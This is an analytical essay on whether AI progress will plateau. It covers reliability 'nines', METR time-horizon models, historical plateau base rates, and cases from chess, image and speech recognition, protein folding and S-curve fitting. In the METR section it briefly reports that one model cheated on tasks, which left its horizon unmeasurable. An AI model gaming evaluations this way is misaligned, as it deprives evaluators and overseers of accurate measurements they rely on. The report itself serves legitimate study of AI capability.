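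The boldest proposal is for a language model to play League of Legends, a game for two teams of five that closely resembles Dota 2. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged T1, the reigning world champions, to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes the rules he proposed. Grok would watch the game through a camera pointed at a monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person. OpenAI Five did not have to interpret images of the game, so the test would be considerably harder in this respect.

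T1 accepted, and its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, predicted that the humans would win. The two sides had not announced a date by April 2026, and as of November there appeared to be no public report that the match had been played.

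## Why do the last failures take longest to remove?

Translation systems, driverless cars and Go programs all kept some rare failures while their average performance improved. Rare failures last longest partly because developers need a lot of testing to find them and even more to prove they are gone. But some of the apparent slowness comes from measuring success in percentage points, which makes steady progress look as if it is stopping.

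### Karpathy's march of nines

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, and more remained. Once a product is used in real conditions, engineers keep finding "pockets of behavior that need patching".

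Karpathy thought the gap between demonstration and product was widest where mistakes do the most harm. He included serious software along with driving, because one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now have before anyone adapts them to a particular job. Karpathy only partly agreed, since language models still had many gaps, but he accepted that software should spread faster because it is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. He called the remaining problems difficult but tractable, so his account supports the view that reliability comes late, but not that capability stalls.

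If a team does the same amount of work every year, Karpathy's rule gives a simple formula for the failure rate:

f(t) = f₀ × 10^(−t/τ)

Here f₀ is the initial failure rate, t is time in years and τ is the number of years it takes to add each nine. Adding two or three nines in five years would put τ between about 1.7 and 2.5. The table uses τ = 2 and an initial failure rate of 10%.

| Year | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Failures per 10,000 attempts |
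|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | 1,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 | 100 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 6 | 99.99% | 0.09 | 1 |

This system's failure rate falls by 68% every year for six years. A chart of its success rate shows one big gain and then little change, but its failure rate forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold drop covers the same distance.

### Other measures that can hide progress

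Which chart matters depends on how people want to use the system. Someone who checks every answer gains little when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, but a company that wants to stop checking would let through a tenth as many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. A product can therefore seem stuck for years while its failure rate falls, then spread quickly once it is reliable enough to use unsupervised, much as Waymo's driverless service did after 2022.

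The total number of failures is also a misleading measure of progress. If a system's failure rate falls tenfold while people use it ten times as much, the total stays the same. Anyone who judges progress by news reports of accidents or invented facts would see no improvement.

Counting failures can also exaggerate progress. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes a year that cost £1 each and one that costs £10,000. If its developers eliminate 990 of the small mistakes, failures fall by 99%, but their total cost falls by only 9%.

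Finally, flawed questions can stop scores from rising, as Marcus noted of MMLU. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer-service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every model's accuracy was significantly higher on those. As systems improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Why a nine may cost more than the last

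Karpathy's rule is one engineer's impression, and there is a good reason why later nines might cost more. Suppose driving consists of separate situations, ranked from the most common to the rarest, and the k-th commonest occurs with probability

pₖ = C × k^(−a)

where a is greater than 1 and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a is 2, the second situation is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. Suppose also that a system handles every situation in its training data and fails in all others. Its failure rate is then the chance that the next situation is missing from the data.

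After n random examples, the data will probably include a situation if its expected number of appearances, n × pₖ, is at least 1. The rarest situation likely to be included has rank K, where n × C × K^(−a) = 1, so

K = (C × n)^(1/a)

The failure rate is roughly the combined probability of everything rarer than that:

f(n) ≈ C × K^(1−a) / (a − 1), which is proportional to n^(−(1−1/a))

When a is 2, the failure rate falls with the square root of the amount of data, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Adding up the exact chance that each situation is missing from the data gives a failure rate of 6.9% after 100 examples, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.069% after a million.

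The amount of data needed depends heavily on how quickly situations become rarer. Each additional nine of reliability multiplies it by 10^(a/(a−1)), where a is higher when situations become rarer faster. This factor is about 32 when a is 3, 1,000 when a is 1.5 and a million when a is 1.2.

This model agrees with Karpathy's if data grows exponentially. If data grows tenfold every d years, each nine takes d × a/(a − 1) years. If a is 2 and data grows tenfold every year, the system gains a nine every two years, as in the table. A fleet of constant size would improve much more slowly, because its data grows only in proportion to time. If it took one year to get the failure rate down to 1%, it would need a hundred years to reach 0.1%. Waymo's driverless mileage roughly tripled or quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, so its data has grown exponentially, but this will continue only as long as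 the fleet keeps expanding at that pace.

Each nine can also take the same effort if engineers fix situations one at a time, starting with the most common, and each situation is a fixed fraction as common as the one before. If that fraction is 80%, the first ten fixes remove about 90% of failures and the next ten remove about 90% of the rest. If the frequency of the kth most common situation is instead proportional to k^(−2), each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last.

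Real systems can improve faster than this model predicts because they generalise. A car that has learned to avoid a fallen ladder will probably avoid a fallen plank too. Developers also simulate rare situations or search their recordings for them instead of waiting to encounter them by chance. But one example may not be enough to learn from, and some situations may never appear in the data, just as the ring attack never appeared in KataGo's self-play. Without a measured value of a for driving or office work, the calculation shows why later nines could take longer, but not how much longer.

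### Why proof takes longer still

Even after developers have removed a rare failure, they need a lot of evidence to show that it is gone. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers.

If a car completes any given mile without a failure with probability R, it completes n miles without one with probability Rⁿ. To conclude with confidence C that the true reliability is at least R, testers need enough failure-free miles that a less reliable car would have been unlikely to manage them:

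n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars fail no more than F times per mile, where F is small, the cars must drive about 3/F miles without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that the cars are at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless total came close to it in June 2026, ten years after the calculation. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

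The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of going that far without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock found that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take much more driving, 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers is safer would take 11 billion miles, and even then the test would have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The same test for reported injuries would take 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Researchers could therefore compare Waymo's injury rate with that of human drivers long before they could say much about deaths.

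Since the required test distance is about 3/F, each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate, even if it took no more work to achieve than the one before. A system may reach a new level of reliability years before anyone can demonstrate it, and its record will look flat in the meantime. A major software update can lengthen the delay, because miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

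The same arithmetic applies to language models. Testers would need about 300 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time on some kind of task, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. Running the test is comparatively easy because language models, unlike cars, can attempt thousands of tasks at once. Writing thousands of varied tasks and checking that each has a correct answer is much harder.

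### Tasks with many steps

Small failure rates compound over a long task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and so completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point per step, but it raises success on a hundred-step task from 37% to 90%. Progress can therefore seem to plateau in tests of single steps while success on whole tasks is rising sharply.

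In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord built a model of AI agents on this idea. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

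Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. If its 50% horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for any other success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which gives the following values.

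| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | T |
| 80% | 0.32 T |
| 90% | T/7 |
| 99% | T/69 |
| 99.9% | T/693 |

An agent that can do a twelve-hour task half the time could thus do only a ten-minute task with 99% reliability. Ord thought this would happen if long tasks were chains of smaller ones, where failing any one could mean failing the whole task, and if agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

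The model also reproduces the march of nines. On short tasks of a fixed length, doubling T halves the failure rate. METR estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, each nine takes about two years, the same as in Karpathy's table.

### Ord's model against METR's measurements

METR fits a curve to each agent's results and uses it to estimate the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, these were 59 and 15 minutes. Their ratio of 0.25 was close enough to Ord's 0.32 that noise could explain the difference. Metavert uses METR's data file to list the values for later models. The third column shows what Ord's model would give.

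| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
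| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes | 0.18 |

All six 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model implies, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3. Agents seem to fail on relatively short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant.

These estimates are very uncertain, though. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for the Mythos preview only as "at least 16 hours", because METR had too few tasks that long for a more precise figure. The table also stops in April 2026. METR could not get a reliable estimate for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks.

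The shape of METR's curve accounts for part of the gap. The curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. To fit those few failures, the whole curve must be shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this by changing every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% one rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth. Errors in the human completion times also tend to make 80% horizons too short.

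A simpler check uses the success rate on short tasks instead of the curve. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on METR's 82 tasks of up to four minutes. Ord's model, with a 12-hour half-life, implies a success rate of at least 99.6%, so Claude failed at least five times as often as it should have. A few faulty tasks could explain the gap, and METR cites research in which people fail even trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. Still, both checks point the same way, so T/69 probably overestimates the 99% horizon.

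Reliability has still improved. The longest task that a leading model could complete 80% of the time grew from 15 minutes to about three hours in the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Mythos preview, although METR enlarged its set of tasks in between.

### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant failure rate. The evidence that persuaded him came from Gus Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

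S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ (kappa) determines how the risk of failure changes. If κ is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Bigger and newer models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

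A κ of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which fits the table well. It also makes the 99% horizon about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 37 seconds. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. He noted that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He concluded that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart where failures are very rare.

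But a falling curve doesn't prove that the risk falls within any single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. It will complete 73% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for every task, it would then complete fewer than 1% of 16-hour tasks. Instead it completes 25%, and nearly all of those are tasks of the kind that suits it. The overall risk appears to fall, even though the risk never changes during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves like METR's cannot rule it out.

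Zhao solves this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task are like one attempt at a two-hour task, so the task length at which both succeed half the time should be half the usual horizon. For four attempts, it should be a quarter. This holds even if some tasks are much harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for one success was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four. In Zhao's model, that means the risk rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit suggests.

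Zhao's test rejected a constant or falling risk for five leading models in METR's first set of data. In the second set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. If human time only loosely reflects how hard a task is for an AI agent, the risk might only seem to rise. Zhao thinks that settling the question would require experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths.

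### Tasks that always fail and tasks that sometimes fail

Repeated attempts also help separate missing ability from unreliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six attempts at one task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3% of the time.

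Assuming GPT-5 succeeded on about half its attempts at tasks with mixed results, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed. These failures mostly reflect a lack of capability, so trying again or working more carefully would not have helped much. The other third came from tasks it could do but did not do consistently. A 50% horizon therefore combines lack of capability with inconsistency, which the plateau argument needs to keep separate.

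Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with failing software tools, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones from the same company. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways and does not always use the same one. If so, a new ability can make an agent less predictable at first, even as the agent completes a larger share of tasks.

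## How often do technologies plateau?

Technologies have often plateaued, and most of those plateaus have ended. A forecaster's estimate of how likely generative AI is to plateau depends heavily on which past cases they count.

### Three remembered cases

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and works out how often an outcome occurred in them. The forecaster starts from that frequency, called the base rate, and adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the new case. For example, someone planning a new kitchen might find that 14 of 20 neighbours' kitchens were finished late, and start from a 70% chance of delay before reading the builder's schedule.

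The plateau argument relies on three cases: machine translation, self-driving cars and Dota 2. That is a small sample, but how the cases were selected is a bigger problem. People cite them because they remember progress slowing there. If cases are chosen for that reason, all of them will show a slowdown, even if slowdowns are rare in general.

Milder selection also distorts the result. Suppose 30% of technologies plateau soon after a big jump, and that those which do are five times as likely to come to mind. Plateaus will then make up this share of the remembered cases:

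(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) = 68%

A fair sample would consist of cases that someone picked without knowing how they turned out.

### Eighteen plateaus in eleven records

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 survey for AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, provides a better sample than three cases recalled from memory. It covers 11 records of performance, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the longest bridge span and the highest temperature at which any material conducts electricity without resistance. Heninger found 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21. Plateaus took up about 44% of all the years in the data.

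Lasers are the most dramatic case. In the 16 years to 1976, they increased the highest intensity of artificial light by a factor of ten billion. The record then did not rise for 19 years. One obstacle was that very intense pulses damaged the equipment that amplified them. In 1985, Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou avoided this by stretching each pulse before amplifying it and compressing it afterwards.

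Most of the other plateaus were also followed by new progress. Only three or four of the 18 were still going when the data ended. One was in the record for the highest altitude a person has reached, which had stood since 1970.

The survey can be turned into a rough base rate. It contains about 470 years of progress and 18 plateaus, so a new plateau began about once in every 26 years of progress. If the risk is the same every year, a technology that is improving now has about a 17% chance of entering a plateau within five years and a 32% chance within ten. (Lindy's law, by contrast, assumes that the longer a trend has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.)

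These figures are rough. Heninger took the series from a 1981 book on technological innovation and from AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps, so they are not a random sample, and none of them is about software. Heninger also judged the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in the energy of particle accelerators, were periods when progress slowed a lot but did not stop. Records are also naturally uneven. The height of the tallest structure barely changed for 46 years after 1963, probably due more to what people wanted to pay for than to the limits of engineering.

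Heninger suggests six possible causes of plateaus:

- a physical limit, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine
- a basic design that engineers have already perfected, so that progress has to wait for a different one
- limits on the size of the system in which people use the technology
- changes in costs, such as cheap fuel that removes the reason to build efficient tractors
- research moving elsewhere, as it did during the Second World War
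- regulation

The last three can stop progress even when the technology could still improve, so a count of plateaus overstates how often methods reach their limits.

### Faster progress after a breakthrough

By contrast, a second study from the same group, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), argues that the first version of a new technology is usually terrible and that progress then speeds up. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a day to carry a message of a few dozen words, and failed after three weeks. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

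The speed of ships crossing the Atlantic doubled over roughly 300 years of sail, then doubled again in about 50 years of steam. Aircraft doubled their crossing speed twice in under 40 years. Korzekwa suggests that first versions can be improved in many easy ways, and that engineers learn faster once they have a working device. If generative AI follows this pattern, progress should be faster after ChatGPT than before it.

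Korzekwa did not check these patterns rigorously, and puts the chance that at least one of the four is mostly wrong at about 50%. Korzekwa considers the speeding-up the least robust. Computer chips are a clear exception, because they improved at a remarkably smooth rate through several changes of technology. The examples also came largely from AI Impacts' list of suspected sudden jumps, which is biased toward technologies with dramatic breakthroughs.

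Some readers objected that anyone can find almost any pattern in the history of technology by choosing the measure and the period. The history of lasers supports this objection. Korzekwa reports that the record for light intensity doubled every six months for over 15 years after 1960, and uses this as an example of acceleration. Heninger follows the same record for another 19 years and uses it as an example of a plateau. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would lead to opposite forecasts in 1976.

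### How airspeed records rose and stopped

A technology can keep improving even as each method it uses reaches its limit, as aircraft show. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about forecasting AI, attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limit, then replaced it. The table gives official records for crewed aircraft.

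| Period | Type of engine | Record at start | Record at end | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1934 | Piston | 267 mph | 441 mph | 16 mph |
| 1934–1939 | Piston | 441 mph | 469 mph | 6 mph |
| 1945–1955 | Jet | 606 mph | 822 mph | 22 mph |
| 1955–1965 | Jet | 822 mph | 2,070 mph | 129 mph |
| 1965–1976 | Jet | 2,070 mph | 2,193 mph | 11 mph |
| Since 1976 | Jet | 2,193 mph | 2,193 mph | 0 |

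The top speed of piston-engined planes plateaued. By 2017 the fastest had reached 532 mph in level flight, a gain of less than 1 mph a year since 1939. One reason is that propellers work badly once their tips approach the speed of sound. A forecaster in 1939 who studied only piston engines would have predicted this plateau but badly underestimated how fast aircraft would become. By 1965 the fastest aircraft flew more than four times as fast as in 1939.

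The flight airspeed record rose most steeply late in its history. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds average growth of 16 mph a year until 1955. In March 1956, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the record by 310 mph in a single flight, equal to 19 years of growth at the earlier rate.

The Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current speed record in July 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane carried into the air by a bomber, had reached 4,519 mph in 1967. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that no country had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. Progress therefore stopped both because a method reached its limit and because work ended, and we could not distinguish these causes from the shape of the curve alone.

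### Forty years of steady chess

None of these series involves AI, so the sample needs AI histories beyond the usual three. Chess has the longest. Players and programs receive Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score this share of the available points, with a draw counting as half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

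A 50-point lead gives an expected score of 57%, and a 500-point lead gives 95%.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs for decades by playing them against one another. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the association's top rating in 1984 at 1,631, about the level of an ordinary club player. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the top rating grew roughly linearly from then until 2018. The biggest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came when the testers introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at the same time.

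In *Horses*, a December 2025 essay, Anthropic researcher Andy Jones uses chess to argue that steady progress can have sudden effects. Jones estimates that chess computers gained 50 Elo points a year over 40 years, and writes that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later. These figures don't quite match, because a swing of that size takes about 760 points and ten years at Jones's rate gives only 500. A 500-point gain would lower the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%, which is still a sudden change from steady progress.

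People disagree about whether linear growth in Elo counts as fast progress. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) argued that computers had become exponentially faster while chess ratings rose only linearly, so AI performance may grow more slowly than its inputs. Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. They are right in one sense, because under the Elo formula every 50 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by 1.33, so steady gains compound. Either way, chess shows no plateau in Elo over several decades.

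Elo ratings are becoming a less reliable measure of progress in chess. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and top programs already draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects ratings to stop at around 4,000 for this reason, though the figure is a guess and one reader of the column put the limit at 3,700 to 3,800. Draws can also make gains look smaller before play is perfect. A contributor to *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), a forum discussion, warned that one popular way of calculating ratings shrinks differences when draws are common. This method may have halved recent gains, making healthy progress look like a slowdown.

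Testers get round the problem by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each program play both. Stockfish, the leading program, is still improving by this measure. Version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points on its predecessor, according to its developers, and version 19 gained up to 44 more later in the year. People have announced the end of progress in computer chess too early before. *time odds matches* describes a prediction from the 1990s that all games would be drawn once programs could look 14 half-moves ahead. Programs passed that depth long ago, and stronger ones kept beating weaker ones.

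### Recognising images and speech

Image recognition scores jumped suddenly and then leveled off. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed to build programs that could identify the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The contest used 1,000 categories, and a program failed on a photograph if none of its five guesses was right.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Fall in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
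|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | | |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 10.5 | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.6 | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% |

A neural network built at the University of Toronto produced the 2012 jump. The share of errors removed each year was as large in 2014 and 2015 as in 2012, then fell, although progress seems to collapse after 2012 when measured in percentage points. By the time the share fell, there was little error left to measure. Karpathy, then a doctoral student, had tested himself on the same task and got 5.1% wrong.

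Roughly 6% of the labels in the answer key were wrong, so the ceiling was lower than 100%. On a stricter version of the test that allows one guess, the best programs passed 90% in 2021 and gained only about a point in the next few years. Image recognition itself still had room to improve. When researchers in Berkeley collected new photographs by the same procedure in 2019, programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them than on the old ones.

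Speech recognition followed a similar course, but it had also plateaued earlier. Its usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, the rate had been levelling off well above 10% before neural networks became dominant. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a neural network to cut it from 23.6% to 16.1%, and by 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1%.

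That was close to the limit of the test, because people disagree about what was said in a mumbled telephone call. Microsoft measured an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers, and IBM measured 5.1% for careful ones. Systems kept improving on other kinds of speech. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 after training on 680,000 hours of audio, was no better than an earlier system at transcribing audiobooks, but made about half as many errors across a range of other recordings.

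### Generating images

The standard score for generated images also ran out of room. Researchers feed real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. They then compare the averages (μ) and the spreads (Σ) of the two collections:

FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g stands for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. For ImageNet pictures 128 pixels wide, the best score fell from 18.65 to 7.4 during 2018. For pictures 256 pixels wide, it fell from 6.95 in 2018 to 3.94 in 2021, 2.27 in 2022 and 1.73 in 2024.

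Each improvement in the FID score was smaller than the last, but even held-out real photographs scored about 1.78. By 2024 researchers could no longer use the score to tell a better generator from a collection of photographs. It also never measured what most users care about, such as whether a picture matches its description. In 2022, generators were notorious for extra fingers and garbled lettering. By 2025 the best could write a legible paragraph on a poster, but FID scores don't reflect that improvement.

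### Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, researchers have tested ways of predicting that shape in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on.

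From 2006 to 2016, the best team's typical score for predicting the structures of the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 out of 100 or below. This was a real plateau, well short of the maximum. DeepMind's AlphaFold then scored about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored 87 in 2020. Someone who extrapolated from the decade to 2016 would not have predicted these gains.

The score soon flattened again, this time because the problem was nearly solved. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* notes that AlphaFold2's predictions for single proteins were often about as accurate as experiments. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants in the 2024 contest, as a group, predicted the overall fold of every target correctly. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and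 Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room for improvement in predicting the protein's backbone, though local details remain difficult.

Researchers have moved on to harder problems, especially how several proteins fit together. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that predicting where antibodies attach to their targets was becoming more feasible in 2024, though some predictions still failed. In 2026, a collaboration that included Google DeepMind published almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. The contest whose results came out in November 2026 included categories for protein complexes, antibodies and the number of copies of each protein in a complex. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese team came first in several of these categories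 with a system that combines several prediction programs. Work on these problems clearly continues, but rankings don't measure how much accuracy has improved since 2024.

Google, however, has largely left the field to others. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* reports that in 2026 the company broke up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to Gemini. If no new version of AlphaFold appears, that will reflect Google's change of strategy.

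### How the choice of cases changes the forecast

The histories above support very different forecasts, depending on the reference class and on what counts as a plateau.

| Reference class | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, driving and Dota 2, as people remember them | Progress slowed and stayed slow | 3 of 3 |
| The 11 series in the AI Impacts survey | A plateau begins within ten years | About 32% |
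| Chess, images, speech, image generation and proteins | The main score became nearly flat within about ten years of a jump | 4 of 5 |
| The same five AI fields | The field itself clearly stopped improving after the jump | 0 of 5 |

Chess is the exception in the third row. In the other four fields, the score flattened because it was close to its ceiling or to the level at which people and experiments disagree with one another. This evidence suggests that scores on today's popular tests of generative AI will flatten within a few years, and that we should infer little about generative AI's abilities when they do.

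The zero in the last row is weak evidence that stalls are rare, because these five fields are famous for AI's success in them. This is the same selection problem in reverse. Where progress is poor, researchers often lose interest, so no long series of scores exists. A fairer sample would include household robots and the robotics programme that OpenAI gave up. All five fields also have answers that a computer can check easily, which makes it easier to train a system and to notice that it has improved. Adding neglected or hard-to-score fields would probably raise the number of stalls, but nobody can say by how much without a list of fields drawn up in advance.

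Even with a larger sample, we would still have to decide which cases belong in it. *if ai is normal technology history is not reassuring* discusses whether the base rate for AI should come from technological revolutions, such as agriculture and industrialisation, or from evolutionary transitions, since AI might amount to a new and smarter species. The survey of tractors and bridges would be a poor guide in either case. It is still a better starting point for judging whether progress will pause in the next few years than three examples chosen because they seemed to have stalled. The survey suggests that a plateau is a serious possibility, but far from the near-certainty that the three examples suggest.

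## Can fitted curves reveal a coming plateau?

A fitted curve can show that progress has already slowed, but it is a poor way to predict a slowdown, because S-curves with very different ceilings look almost the same at the start. In February 2026, three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted an S-curve to a well-known record of AI progress and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. Within three months, a model added to the same record scored more than twice the curve's ceiling.

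### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The most common formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets how steeply the curve rises, and t₀ is the inflection point. At t₀ the exponential term equals 1, so performance is half the ceiling.

Well before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and leaving out the 1 makes little difference:

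h(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀))

This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2/r. If the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, the early curve stays the same, because the higher ceiling doubles the early values and the delay halves them. Repeating this ten times gives a curve with a ceiling about a thousand times higher that fits the early data just as well.

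The table compares a curve with a ceiling of 100, a curve with a ceiling of 200 whose growth peaks one doubling time later, and an exponential with no ceiling. Time is measured in doubling times from the first curve's inflection point.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| −4 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| −2 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| 0 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
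| +2 | 80 | 133 | 400 |
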